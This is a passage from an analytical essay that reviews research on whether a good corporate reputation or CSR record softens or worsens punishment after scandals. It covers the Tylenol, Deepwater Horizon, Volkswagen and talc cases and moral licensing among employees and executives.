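Janney and Gove (2011), in *Reputation and corporate social responsibility aberrations, trends, and hypocrisy*, studied the stock-option backdating scandal. Companies had recorded grants of share options as if made on an earlier day, when the share price was lower, which made the options more valuable to the executives who received them. As Chen and colleagues summarise the results, investors punished companies more harshly when their good record was in the same domain as the wrongdoing, which for backdating is corporate governance. *Corporate social responsibility*,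 an article in European Financial Management, reports that after revelations of financial wrongdoing, share prices fell less at companies with good CSR. This is consistent with the idea that a good record in a different domain softens the punishment.

*CEO hypocrisy* tests the hypothesis using press coverage of chief executives' pay at large US companies from 1992 to 2007. The researchers estimated what each chief executive would normally earn, given factors such as skill and effort, and counted anything above that as excess pay. Overpaid chief executives were more likely to get bad press if their company gave generously to charity. Good conduct in unrelated areas, such as diversity and the environment, made bad press less likely.

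This supports the hypothesis only if charity and executive pay belong to the same domain. The researchers argue that they do, since both concern how fairly people share money. But the treatment of staff seems at least as close to executive pay as charity is, and the researchers expected good treatment of staff to soften criticism. If researchers can define a domain to suit each case, they can fit the hypothesis to almost any result.

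Hickman and Wong-On-Wing (2024), in *Corporate Social Responsibility as Insurance*, compared investors' reactions to ordinary business failures with their reactions to failures in a company's social or environmental conduct. A focus on CSR softened investors' reactions only to the ordinary failures. They also predicted that, after a social or environmental failure, investors would judge a company that emphasised CSR more harshly than a traditional one. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant. The experiments therefore provide better evidence that CSR's protection is limited than that CSR backfires.

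Chen and colleagues tested the hypothesis most directly. They recruited 515 British adults, of whom 325 passed a check that they had read the material carefully. The participants read about a fictional retailer that closed a shop. The retailer found new jobs for most of its middle and senior staff but didn't help its young workers find any, and local youth unemployment rose to more than double the national average.

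Some participants had first read that the retailer gave £2 million every year, whatever its profits, to reduce rural youth unemployment. Others had read that it gave the same amount to protect wild birds. A third set had read that it gave little to one of these causes, and only when profits allowed. The rest had read nothing about its record.

Participants rated the retailer's hypocrisy on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.75 if it had a strong record and 4.50 if they knew nothing about its record. A weak record made almost no difference, with an average of 4.42. The strong record therefore helped in itself, as it did in the Pharmaio experiment. An earlier experiment with 190 people gave weaker support. A strong record lowered the rating by 0.37 points compared with no information, but the *p*-value was 0.09, so a gap at least that large would occur about one time in eleven if the record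 had no effect.

Chen and colleagues report that, compared with a weak record, a strong one reduced perceived hypocrisy in both domains, but by less when the record also concerned youth unemployment. The size of the difference is unclear because some of the averages in their manuscript must be wrong. They give the perceived hypocrisy of retailers with weak records as 5.79 in one domain and 5.71 in the other, which cannot produce an overall average of 4.42. The same two figures appear earlier as ratings of how responsible retailers with strong records seemed, so someone probably copied them by mistake.

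The test statistics offer a rough alternative, provided that they are correct. With three groups, the share of the variation in hypocrisy ratings that the retailer's record explains is

2*F* / (2*F* + *d*),

where *d* is the number of degrees of freedom left over, which is close to the number of participants. For different domains, *F* is 8.71 and *d* is 120, which gives about 13 percent. For the same domain, *F* is 5.15 and *d* is 134, which gives about 7 percent. On these figures, a record in the same domain had a weaker effect, but it still helped.

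### Universities that broke the rules of college sport

Zavyalova and colleagues' study of donations is a harder test for the hypothesis, because the reputation and the wrongdoing were in different domains. They counted a university as highly regarded if it was in the top 50 of the U.S. News & World Report rankings, which rank universities overall, not their sports teams. The wrongdoing consisted of major breaches of college sports rules between 1999 and 2009, such as illegal payments to athletes.

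A case involving one violation was associated with a drop in non-alumni gifts of about $163,000, or 4.1 percent, at a typical top-50 university, but only about $13,000, or 1.1 percent, at other universities. The same-domain hypothesis predicts the opposite, that a good academic reputation should protect a university from the effects of a sports scandal.

Alumni gifts rose by about $201,000 at the top-50 university and fell by about $11,000 at a typical university outside the top 50. Across both groups of donors combined, the top-50 university gained about $39,000 after one violation, while the lower-ranked university lost about $24,000. Alumni gifts to highly ranked universities peaked at two or three violations.

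Zavyalova and colleagues argue that alumni who identify with a university have a reason to play down a scandal, because it reflects on them too. When a reporter exposed sham classes for athletes at the University of North Carolina, many fans and alumni were angry with the reporter.

The researchers also defined a good reputation by success in football or basketball, which put the reputation and the violation in the same domain. With this definition, they found neither the penalty from outsiders nor the support from alumni. They suggest that sports fans may not think breaking these rules is bad. That is plausible, but it means that a shared domain matters only if the audience cares about the violation.

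The penalty from outsiders also depends somewhat on how many universities are counted as highly regarded. It held when the researchers counted the top 45, but was no longer statistically significant when they counted the top 55. Cases with more violations got more newspaper coverage, but the researchers found no evidence that this coverage explained donors' reactions. This gives little support to the idea that admired organisations suffer because their scandals are more prominent, although donors could have heard about the violations in other ways.

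### How well the hypothesis holds up

The table sets the same-domain hypothesis against these results and two from the research on share prices.

| Study | Good record | Bad event | Effect of the record | Fits the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Liability of Good Reputation* | Car quality | Recalls | Larger loss | Yes |
| Janney and Gove | Same domain as the scandal | Option backdating | Larger loss than with a record in another domain | Yes, but no comparison with having no record |
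| *CEO hypocrisy* | Charity | Excessive pay | More bad press | Only if charity and pay share a domain |
| | Diversity, environment | Excessive pay | Less bad press | Yes |
| Hickman and Wong-On-Wing | CSR | Ordinary failure | Milder reaction | Yes |
| | CSR | Failure of responsibility | No clear effect | Partly |
| Chen and colleagues | Charity for another cause | Harm to young workers | Less perceived hypocrisy | Yes |
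| | Charity for young people | Harm to young workers | Less perceived hypocrisy, but a weaker effect | No |
| Zavyalova and colleagues | University ranking | Sports violations | Outsiders gave less, alumni more | Only for alumni |
| | Sporting success | Sports violations | No clear effect | No |
| Pfarrer and colleagues | General reputation | Disappointing earnings | Smaller loss | No, if the reputation partly rests on earnings |
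| Flammer | Environment | Environmental harm | Smaller loss (weak evidence) | No |
| Krüger | Communities | Bad news about communities | Smaller loss (weak evidence) | No |

There is fairly good evidence that a good record protects an organization when the crisis is in a different area from the record, with outside donors to universities as the main exception. There is much less evidence that a record backfires when the crisis is in the same area. A record often protects a company less in that case, but that doesn't mean the company would be better off without one. The clearest case of a larger loss in the same area is the carmakers, but their reputation was for quality, so hypocrisy may not be the cause. Minor and Morgan's result for harmful companies that also did good is too uncertain to add much.

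### When the bad act casts doubt on the good one

Whether good deeds look hypocritical may depend more on whether the later wrong makes people doubt the motive behind them than on their subject. *CEO hypocrisy* explains the reaction to executive pay this way. A chief executive who gives the company's money to charity pays almost nothing himself, but turning down an excessive salary would cost him a lot. If he is generous only when it costs him little, people have reason to think his generosity was never sincere. Chen and colleagues describe a similar finding by Scheidler and others, who studied companies that treated outsiders better than their own staff. Employees who saw this as hypocrisy were more emotionally exhausted and more likely to leave.

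The retailer in Chen and colleagues' experiment had given money in good years and bad, so participants had some reason to believe that it cared about young people even after it failed its own young workers. Those who read about a strong record thought the company was warmer and more sincere, which accounted for their lower ratings of hypocrisy. Their views of its competence did not explain the lower ratings. This supports Godfrey's emphasis on motives, although the researchers randomly assigned only the company's record, not how warm or sincere participants thought it was.

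The hypocrisy penalty can also improve how executives behave. *CEO hypocrisy* reports that excess pay fell significantly after public criticism when the chief executive looked hypocritical. If the threat of such criticism deters other executives, the penalty provides some of the discipline that reputational insurance might remove.

A reputation for safety is often a reputation for both quality and virtue. If a carmaker known for safety recalls a model because of a defect it could not have found, buyers may value its cars less but have no reason to call it a hypocrite. If it knew about the defect and hid it, as Volkswagen hid the emissions of its diesel cars, it can lose the premium buyers paid for safety and face the hypocrisy penalty as well.

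## The Tylenol, Deepwater Horizon and Volkswagen emissions crises

Johnson & Johnson, BP and Volkswagen all had good reputations when their most famous crises began, and all three companies survived. They differ most in how much they were to blame. An outsider poisoned Johnson & Johnson's pills, BP and its contractors made mistakes while drilling a well, and Volkswagen cheated on purpose.

### Tylenol in 1982

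Tylenol was the leading pain reliever in the US in 1982. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson, had a 1943 "credo" that put patients and doctors first and shareholders last. Over three days from 29 September that year, cyanide that someone had put into Extra-Strength Tylenol killed seven people in and around Chicago, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Cyanide, Tylenol and How Free Markets Make You Safer*. Investigators concluded that someone had tampered with the bottles after they left the factory. No one has ever been convicted of the murders.

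The company recalled 31 million bottles on 5 October, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022), and later brought Tylenol back in tamper-evident packaging. The brand lost most of its sales within weeks but regained most of them within about a year. TIME's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) reported that public confidence had returned and predicted that business schools would study the company's decisions for a long time. Business schools still teach the case, usually as a model of how to handle a crisis.

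The recovery was more costly than this suggests. In *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, Mitchell (1989) used share prices to estimate what the poisonings cost Johnson & Johnson's shareholders. Part of the loss came from direct costs such as the recall, and other makers of pain relievers shared another part. The total was far larger than these two parts combined, and Mitchell attributes the rest to brand damage. Pearsall (2002), who reviewed Mitchell's method, concludes more cautiously that the loss was at least partly lost brand value.

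Mitchell takes this as support for a theory by the economists Klein and Leffler that customers can trust a well-known brand because its owner would lose the extra income the name earns if quality fell. The theory explains why companies avoid cheating their customers, but Johnson & Johnson had not cheated anyone. Investors evidently expected customers to leave anyway. Some customers may have blamed the company for selling bottles that were easy to tamper with, while others may have been afraid to swallow the pills without blaming anyone. Goodwill can soften blame, but it is hard to see how it would reduce that fear.

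A large fall in the share price can be followed by a good recovery in sales. The fall reflected investors' expectations in the autumn of 1982, which may have been too pessimistic. If so, the shares should have regained some of the loss as sales returned. A company can also regain its market share and still be worth less than before, because new packaging, advertising and discounts cost money.

In 1986 someone poisoned Tylenol again, and Johnson & Johnson's shares again fell significantly. Mitchell found no significant losses after similar poisonings of much less prominent brands. The most successful brand therefore lost the most, as did the carmakers with the best reputations for quality after recalls. The second loss also suggests that Tylenol had rebuilt much of its value by 1986, since it would otherwise have had little to lose. Shareholders still lost money in the second crisis despite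 the company's celebrated handling of the first.

### Johnson & Johnson's talc litigation

The lawsuits over Johnson & Johnson's baby powder are a harder test of its goodwill because they concern the company's own conduct. Plaintiffs argue that its talc caused their cancer and that the company knew or should have known of the risk, as Nayer explains in *Massive J&J Talc Powder Case Moves Towards Finale*. Johnson & Johnson says its talc was safe and contained no asbestos. It replaced talc with cornstarch in the US in 2020 and elsewhere in 2023.

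Johnson & Johnson won some of its early talc trials and persuaded judges to reduce other verdicts, but one jury awarded billions of dollars to 22 women, according to Insurance Journal's *Johnson & Johnson Announces $5.5 Billion Settlement of Talc Lawsuits* (2026). The company then tried three times to settle the claims through the bankruptcy of a subsidiary, offering $8.9 billion in the second attempt (Fortune, 2023). All three attempts failed, and the lawsuits resumed in March 2025.

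Juries have since reached very different verdicts. In October 2025 a Los Angeles jury awarded $966 million to the family of a woman who died of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. Two months later a Baltimore jury awarded $1.5 billion to another woman with the disease, the largest talc verdict for a single plaintiff, according to *$5.5B Talc Settlement Offer May End Baby Powder Lawsuits* (2026). But in 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that the company had not been negligent in a case about three women who died of ovarian cancer, according to Law360's *J&J Cleared Of Talc Liability In LA Bellwether Trial*.

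The ovarian cancer cases turned in the company's favour in July 2026. Two of the plaintiffs' experts had said they could not completely rule out other causes of the cancers. A federal magistrate judge therefore doubted whether any of the about 69,000 plaintiffs could prove that talc had caused their own cancer, and ordered them to explain why she should not dismiss their cases (Claims Journal's *Judge Casts Doubt on 69,000 Cases Alleging J&J Talc Caused Cancer* (2026)).

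Five days later Johnson & Johnson (2026) announced that it would pay $5.5 billion to settle about 76,000 ovarian cancer claims, an average of about $72,000 each, if at least 95 percent of the claimants take part. A lawyer who helped negotiate the deal told Insurance Journal that the total could reach $7 billion or more because the agreement has no cap. *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose more than 2 percent before the market opened the next day.

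The settlement does not cover future claims, and trials over mesothelioma have continued. In September 2026 a Massachusetts jury found that talc had not caused a woman's fatal cancer, but that the powder should have carried a warning (Fisher, 2026, in *J&J wins trial over Massachusetts woman's talc lawsuit*). Another Massachusetts jury found that the company had caused a former talc user's mesothelioma, but not the user's death, and awarded $1.9 million (Law360, *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer*).

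Any goodwill Johnson & Johnson still had from its 1982 Tylenol response did not prevent tens of thousands of lawsuits or the largest verdicts. It may still have helped, since a less trusted company might have paid more. The company's best results in 2026 came from doubts about the scientific evidence, which would have helped any defendant. A better test would compare Johnson & Johnson with an obscure seller of the same powder that faced the same claims.

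The talc cases also differ from the Tylenol poisonings in too many ways to show how long goodwill lasts. Almost 40 years passed between the Tylenol recall and the end of the company's US talc sales. In 1982 the company could act quickly without admitting fault because a criminal had clearly done the harm, whereas withdrawing baby powder at the first lawsuit would have looked like admitting fault.

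### BP and the Deepwater Horizon spill

From 2000 to 2008 BP ran a campaign called "Beyond Petroleum", with a new logo of a green and yellow sun. In one television advertisement, BP asked whether business could "be a force for good" and answered that it thought so. The campaign won several industry awards. In a 2008 survey by the marketing firm Landor Associates, 33 percent of respondents considered BP a green brand, and respondents ranked it the greenest of the large oil companies. Since the campaign began, Greenpeace and other campaigners had accused BP of greenwashing, which means making false or exaggerated environmental claims.

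BP's safety record did not match this image. In 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and in 2006 a corroded pipeline leaked oil in Alaska. BP still led other oil companies in the 2008 survey, which came after both accidents.

In April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people. About 206 million gallons of oil escaped before engineers contained the leak in July. A national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors, and found that many of the decisions that raised the risk had saved the companies time and money.

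BP's image did not save the company from a very large loss. Its shares lost about half their value in just over two months. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4 billion, and its total costs eventually exceeded $60 billion. Investors also sued over its earlier statements about safety.

#### What happened at the petrol stations

Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2020), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, studied whether drivers punished BP and whether the campaign softened the punishment. They used weekly data from 2009 and 2010 on 5,526 petrol stations in the eastern and central US. For each station they calculated the net price, the retail price minus the state's wholesale price. They also had sales volumes for most stations, but only for purchases made with a particular fleet card, used by customers such as professional drivers and employees of small firms.

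Petrol prices change for many reasons, so a fall in BP's prices after the spill would prove little. The study therefore compares changes rather than levels:

effect of the spill = change at BP stations − change at other stations.

This difference-in-differences design assumes that without the spill, prices would have changed by the same amount at both kinds of station. The comparison stations were in postal areas without a BP station, because the spill may also have affected stations near BP ones.

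The average net price at the other stations rose by 5.6 cents a gallon from the months before the spill to the five months during it. At BP stations it rose by 4.5 cents, so the estimated effect of the spill is −1.1 cents a gallon. Fleet-card sales at BP stations fell by 4.2 percent relative to sales at the other stations. The next table shows how the effects on price and sales changed over the year.

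| Month in 2010 | Effect on BP's net price (cents per gallon) | Effect on BP's fleet-card sales |
|---|---:|---:|
| May | −2.9 | −4.2% |
| June | −1.5 | −7.5% |
| July | −0.3 (not significant) | −5.3% |
| August | −1.4 | −6.7% |
| September | +0.5 (not significant) | −1.1% (not significant) |
| October | −0.7 | −2.5% |
| November | +0.1 (not significant) | −3.9% |
| December | −0.7 | −4.8% |

The loss in May was about 18 percent of the industry's usual margin of 16.3 cents. Prices had mostly recovered by the autumn, but fleet-card sales in December were still almost 5 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Public interest faded sooner, with Google searches for "oil spill" peaking on 4 June.

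Independent dealers own or lease most US petrol stations and sign long contracts to sell one brand. Drivers who avoided BP were therefore partly punishing local business owners who had nothing to do with the well.

#### Whether the advertising helped

Barrage and colleagues tested the campaign by examining whether BP stations lost less in media markets where BP had advertised more. They added up what BP spent in each market between 2000 and 2008 on advertising its corporate name, its fuels and environmental themes, which averaged about $1.64 million per market.

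In a simple comparison, people were more forgiving of BP after the spill in places where it had advertised more. But BP may have advertised most where people already liked it, and they might have forgiven it without any advertising. The researchers needed differences in advertising unrelated to local opinion of BP, and they found them in election calendars. Candidates buy a lot of advertising, which leaves less room for companies and raises the price. The law sets election dates years ahead, so the number of elections for mayor, governor and senator should affect how people reacted to the spill only through how much BP had advertised. Economists call such a variable an instrument.

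Using this instrument, the study found that an extra $3.6 million of advertising (one standard deviation) reduced the loss by 1.44 cents a gallon. A station in a market with average advertising lost about 1.5 cents a gallon, so the extra advertising would have cancelled nearly all of the loss.

The size of this protection is very uncertain, as the estimate is about twice its standard error. The simple comparison implies only about 0.4 cents for the same amount of advertising. When the researchers counted television advertisements instead of dollars, the election method gave 2.28 cents, which is more than the entire loss. Taken literally, that estimate implies that BP stations in heavily advertised markets gained from the spill.

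The instrument also seems too strongly related to advertising. In areas with BP stations, each additional election was associated with about $1.5 million less BP advertising over the nine years, nearly as much as the average market received. One more election seems unlikely to displace that much advertising, so the number of elections may also reflect some other difference between cities. Barrage and colleagues looked for such differences and found no significant link between the number of elections and household income, BP's share of stations or environmental attitudes.

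The advertising protected prices, but the study found no effect on fleet-card sales. This may be because fleet drivers are not typical customers, or because stations cut prices to keep their customers, in which case lost goodwill would appear mainly in prices.

The evidence for a longer-lasting benefit is weaker. In markets where BP had advertised less than the median, its share of local stations fell by about 0.7 percentage points from an average of 11 percent, presumably because some dealers switched to other brands. Markets where BP had advertised more showed no detectable fall. The researchers call this result only suggestive, since they could not account for everything that BP and its competitors did afterwards.

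#### Green advertising and green customers

Barrage and colleagues found that BP's corporate advertising, most of which probably had a green message, protected its prices more in greener areas. They measured how green each postal area was by its hybrid cars, green buildings, donations to the Green Party and the state's membership of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. The finding is the opposite of what the same-domain hypothesis predicts, which is that green advertising should have made an oil spill worse for BP, especially among people who care about the environment.

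They also separated this corporate advertising from advertisements for individual stations, convenience stores and credit cards. An extra $1 million of corporate advertising reduced the loss by roughly 0.2 cents a gallon in the greener areas. It increased the loss by about 0.4 cents in the less green areas, though this result was significant only at a looser threshold. Advertisements for stations and stores showed the reverse pattern and seemed to help most in the less green areas.

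If these results are right, a green image helped BP with customers who valued it and may have hurt it with others. But the researchers had only one instrument and could not use it for two kinds of advertising at once, so these figures come from simple comparisons. BP also probably bought both kinds of advertising in the same places, so their effects are hard to separate.

Barrage and colleagues suggest that the campaign led drivers to see the spill as bad luck rather than bad management, as Minor and Morgan's theory predicts, but they did not ask drivers what they believed. Habit or a general liking for the brand could also have kept customers loyal, although neither explains why the corporate advertising worked better in greener areas.

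#### How much the protection was worth

The losses at the pump were small compared with BP's other costs. As an illustration, if 10,000 BP stations each normally sold 100,000 gallons a month, a price cut of 1.1 cents a gallon for five months would cost them about $55 million. Losing 4.2 percent of their sales at the usual margin would cost about $34 million more. Together, these losses equal around 2 percent of the $4 billion BP agreed to pay in the criminal case alone.

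The advertising would also have been expensive as insurance. To recover $3.6 million by saving 1.44 cents a gallon, the BP stations in a market would have had to sell 250 million gallons in the five months of the spill. If each station sold 100,000 gallons a month, the market would have needed 500 of them. Even this calculation assumes that BP knew a spill was coming. The campaign may still have paid for itself by selling more petrol in ordinary years, or by keeping dealers from leaving.

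Barrage and colleagues conclude that companies may have a reason to advertise concern for the environment without acting on it. They doubt that rules on truthful advertising would solve the problem, because a company can use pictures of nature to look green without stating anything false. They prefer taxes and penalties, which make pollution more expensive.

### Volkswagen in 2015

In September 2015 the Dow Jones Sustainability Index ranked Volkswagen as the world's most sustainable carmaker. About a week later, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, and for more than a year it had given regulators false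 technical explanations for the high readings.

A good record should help a company most when people are unsure whether it was careless, but Volkswagen was clearly at fault. The ranking was also poor evidence of Volkswagen's conduct, since the index relied heavily on companies' own answers to a questionnaire. Volkswagen had also marketed its diesels as clean, which exposed it to the hypocrisy penalty.

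Volkswagen's shares fell by about a third in two trading days, and fines, settlements and repairs eventually cost it more than €30 billion. Yet in 2016 it sold about 10.3 million vehicles, more than in the year before the scandal, and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. These sales may not mean that customers forgave Volkswagen. About four in ten of the vehicles went to China, where it sold hardly any diesel cars, so many buyers had little reason to feel cheated. Some buyers of Audis, Škodas and Seats may not have known that Volkswagen owned those brands.

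#### The damage to other German carmakers

The scandal also hurt other German carmakers. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) compared these companies with non-German carmakers in the US before and after the scandal. They also used a model of how buyers choose between cars to express the damage in dollars. Buyers valued a car from these German companies at $2,057 less on average, which reduced the companies' annual sales by 34.6 percent. Internet searches and the tone of Twitter messages supported the view that reputational damage was the cause.

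An earlier version of *Firms and Collective Reputation* estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost US sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. The largest of the three effects it separated was the damage to the reputation of German carmakers in general. Buyers turning away from diesel cars added to the loss, and buyers switching from Volkswagen to another German brand reduced it.

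The 34.6 percent fall in sales is surprisingly large for a loss of $2,057 per car. The vehicles in the earlier version were worth about $50,000 each, so buyers' valuations fell by only about 4 percent of the price. The companies' sales would fall by a third only if buyers were very ready to switch to a car from another country. The dollar estimate seems more believable than the estimate of lost sales, which depends heavily on how easily buyers switch in the model.

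BMW and Mercedes-Benz had profited for decades from the reputation of German engineering, which Volkswagen helped to create and then damaged. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, advises companies that share a reputation to prepare for a scandal at one of the others. The study does not test whether better CSR records would have protected BMW and Mercedes-Benz, the way CSR seems to have protected Chinese companies that shared a director with a polluter.

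Buyers had some reason to be suspicious. If one German carmaker could not meet US limits without cheating, others with similar engines might have had the same problem. In 2020 Daimler, which owned Mercedes-Benz, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle US claims that its diesels had also cheated on emissions tests.

### Rival explanations for the recoveries

Good reputations are only one of several possible reasons why these companies recovered as they did. The table compares the three crises.

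| | Tylenol | BP | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation beforehand | Leading brand, trusted maker | Greenest large oil company in surveys | Top carmaker in a sustainability index |
| Fault | An outsider's crime | Mistakes by BP and its contractors | Deliberate deception |
| Response | Recall of 31 million bottles within a week | Almost three months to contain the leak | False explanations for over a year |
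| Customers' cost of switching | Very low | Low for drivers, high for dealers | High for owners, lower for new buyers |
| Sales afterwards | Mostly recovered in about a year | Prices mostly recovered by autumn, fleet-card sales did not | Above the earlier level worldwide in the next year |

Fault does not fully explain how the three companies fared. Volkswagen behaved worst, but its worldwide sales recovered about as fast as Tylenol's. BP did not intend to cause a spill, yet it paid more than Volkswagen, partly because it had to pay for enormous damage.

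A fast response may have helped Tylenol, but Volkswagen's sales recovered after a slow and dishonest one. How quickly a company responds also depends on whether it is at fault, because it can tell the public everything at once if it has done nothing wrong but has a reason to delay if it has cheated.

Market power could explain why the two largest brands, Tylenol and Volkswagen, did well. Tylenol led its market and could afford to relaunch, and Volkswagen could rely on its other brands and on sales in China. But Tylenol's leading position also gave it more to lose, and Mitchell found significant losses only for the market leader.

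Low switching costs can speed up both the fall in sales after a crisis and the recovery. Someone who stops buying Tylenol can switch to another pill for a few dollars and switch back just as easily, but someone who buys a Toyota instead of a Volkswagen may not choose another car for years. A quick recovery may therefore reflect how often people buy a product more than whether they have forgiven its maker.

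All three companies had good reputations beforehand, so comparing them provides almost no evidence about reputation's effect. Isolating that effect would require an otherwise similar crisis at a company with a poor reputation. With only three cases, many combinations of the five possible explanations fit the facts equally well. Adding the talc litigation doesn't help much, because it differs from the other cases in the kind of harm, the length of the dispute and the strength of the evidence.

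The BP study comes closest to isolating reputation because it compares markets within a single crisis. Drivers everywhere reacted to the same company, spill and slow response, but they had seen different amounts of BP's advertising, and election calendars made part of that difference close to random. Local competition and switching costs could also vary between markets, but they would distort the result only if they varied with the number of elections.

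The study isolates the effect of BP's image, however, because drivers had seen different amounts of its advertising while its drilling practices were the same for all of them. The results suggest that looking responsible can soften customers' reactions a little, but they cannot show whether a company that really had been careful would have earned more leniency.

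## Whether good deeds loosen conduct inside the company

Luo, Kaul and Seo (2018), in *Winning us with trifles*, found that charitable donations gave US oil companies insurance-like protection, but that the companies that gave more went on to have more oil spills. If generosity itself makes people inside a company less careful, donating to protect its reputation also raises the risk of the crises it wants protection from.

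Luo and colleagues attribute the pattern to adverse selection, in which the worst risks buy the most insurance, as Godfrey's formula would predict. If they are right, companies more prone to spills give more to charity, but the giving doesn't cause the spills.

Another possibility is moral hazard, where people with insurance may take less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. A fully insured driver, for example, may park on a rough street. In Minor's model, charity makes managers less careful in the same way.

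Moral licensing is the tendency to allow oneself worse conduct after doing something good. It does not depend on calculating the consequences. A manager can skip an inspection simply because she feels she is already a good person, even if she expects no leniency and does not know that the company's record protects it. Licensing could therefore affect junior staff who have nothing to gain from a steadier share price. Insurers limit moral hazard by making customers pay part of each loss, but this would do little to limit licensing, because the person is not weighing up losses.

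A fairly small loss of care could cancel the financial benefit of a good record. Suppose a company has a 3 percent chance of a recall each year, and a recall would cost its shareholders $600 million, or $400 million if the company has a good record. The record cuts the expected yearly loss from $18 million to $12 million. If good deeds also made staff careless enough to raise the chance to 4.5 percent, the expected loss would return to $18 million. Any increase in the chance of a recall would leave customers worse off.

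### Workers who heard about their employer's donation

The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe images. The workers did not know they were in a study. List and Momeni paid part of the wage in advance, so workers could take the money and leave the job unfinished. Workers could also avoid an image by reporting it as unreadable. Some workers read that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education work.

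The published article *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports that, among more than 1,500 workers, 24 percent more shirked when their employer introduced CSR. This increase is relative, so if 25 workers in 100 would have shirked without CSR, about 31 would shirk with it.

Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes the research as involving more than 3,000 workers and reports slightly different results. The number of cheaters rose by 20 percent and the average amount of cheating per worker by 11 percent, while the quality of the work did not change significantly. When the employer described the gift as a donation "on behalf of the workers", there were 30 percent more cheaters than in the control group.

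Licensing would explain this, because the wording makes the employer's gift more like the workers' own good deed. But workers might also resent an employer for giving away, in their name, money it could have paid them. Or they might assume that a charitable employer is unlikely to punish them, which would be a kind of moral hazard. The article claims only that the pattern is consistent with a model of licensing.

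In a second experiment, List and Momeni redirected part of workers' wages to CSR. Cheating rose by 25 percent when they redirected 5 percent of the wage and by 53 percent when they redirected 29 percent. Resentment seems at least as likely an explanation here as moral licensing, since these workers were earning less.

Research by Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier suggests that workers care about why an employer gives. About 3,000 temporary workers wrote three advertising slogans and could then write three more. Without a donation, 61 percent wrote the second set, compared with 52 percent when the employer offered to donate to Doctors Without Borders. The share fell further when the donation depended on the extra work. Meier concludes that using charity to get more effort out of people backfires. The same suspicion of an employer's motives could have led List and Momeni's workers to cheat, although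 declining optional work is not itself misconduct.

Pressure to do good may also matter. Sam Yam and three co-researchers surveyed employees and managers in China and the US about helpful acts at work, such as helping a colleague catch up after an absence. Employees felt more entitled afterwards only if they had helped largely because of outside pressure, and this entitlement led to misbehaviour such as taking things from the office. If that is right, compulsory volunteering days are more likely to lead to misbehaviour than voluntary ones.

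### Chief executives and later misconduct

A chief executive can do a company much more harm than a transcriber who cheats, and can put the whole company at risk. Ormiston and Wong (2013) predicted that companies would behave less responsibly after a period of good conduct, because their leaders would feel they had earned some moral credit. They expected a stronger effect under leaders who display their morality in public, a trait psychologists call moral identity symbolization.

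Both predictions held in their sample. Nealon, writing for the University of California, reports that they started with the 2002 Fortune 500 list of large US companies and kept the 49 whose chief executives had enough press coverage to study, at least ten articles of about 1,000 words. These companies included IBM, Nike and Pepsi. For about every five responsible acts, a company later committed one irresponsible one.

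The ratio describes only how good and bad deeds went together and doesn't show that the good deeds led to the bad ones. A large company does more and attracts more attention, so it can easily have long records of both. A company that keeps causing harm and trying to make up for it would also show good deeds followed by bad ones, and Kang and colleagues found that CSR often did follow irresponsible conduct. The sample is also small. With 49 companies, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so studies of this size tend to miss modest relationships and exaggerate those they find.

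The role of the leader's public image is the more distinctive result. It fits licensing, but a chief executive who cares a great deal about looking moral may also use good works to hide problems.

A much larger study by Perkins, Liu and colleagues, *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, reaches a similar conclusion. It compared each company's social performance with a target based on the company's past performance and that of its peers. Companies that beat the target then did less CSR, behaved less responsibly, or both, while those that fell short tended to improve. Beating the target had a larger effect on irresponsible conduct than on CSR, according to the study's *Supplementary Document*, which reports results for 7,412 observations.

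Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. If a company's conduct never changes but its rating varies around 50 by luck, a year at 60 will usually be followed by one nearer 50, and a year at 40 by an improvement. The results of a check using a separate risk measure, from the data firm RepRisk, look much like this. For each point by which a company's risk score beat its target, the score worsened by about one point the next year, a complete return to the target.

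Other results in the study are harder to attribute to chance. The pattern was weaker at companies with many short-term investors, who leave managers less freedom to act on their feelings. Perkins and colleagues also ran experiments in which a better image of the firm improved managers' moral view of themselves, and this affected their choices about CSR. These experiments are more direct evidence of licensing than company ratings, though they involved experimental tasks rather than real company decisions.

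### Staff who behave better at a responsible company

CSR can also bring in people who work harder. In an experiment that Chicago Booth describes, List, Daniel Hedblom and Brent Hickman set up a data-collection company and hired 170 part-time workers in 12 US cities. Some applicants learned that the work would benefit underprivileged children. This raised interest in the job by 26 percent, compared with 33 percent for offering $15 an hour instead of $11. Those who took the job worked faster and chose to work longer hours. Women were 40 percent more productive, and men did more accurate work.

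List therefore has evidence that CSR improves work and that it encourages cheating. The good deed differed between the two experiments. In the data-collection company, the work itself helped the children, so an employee who neglected it would let them down. A transcriber who reported a readable image as unreadable took nothing away from UNICEF. Licensing may be a bigger danger when the good deed is separate from the job, as a donation usually is, than when the good deed is doing the job well.

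Vanessa Burbano and Bennett Chiles came to nearly the opposite conclusion about honesty in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (2018). In their study of full-time US workers, CSR made people less willing to say they would lie to their employer. The workers seemed to feel worse about behaving badly towards an employer that was doing good. This study measured only stated intentions, so Burbano and Chiles also ran a field experiment on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that List and Momeni had used.

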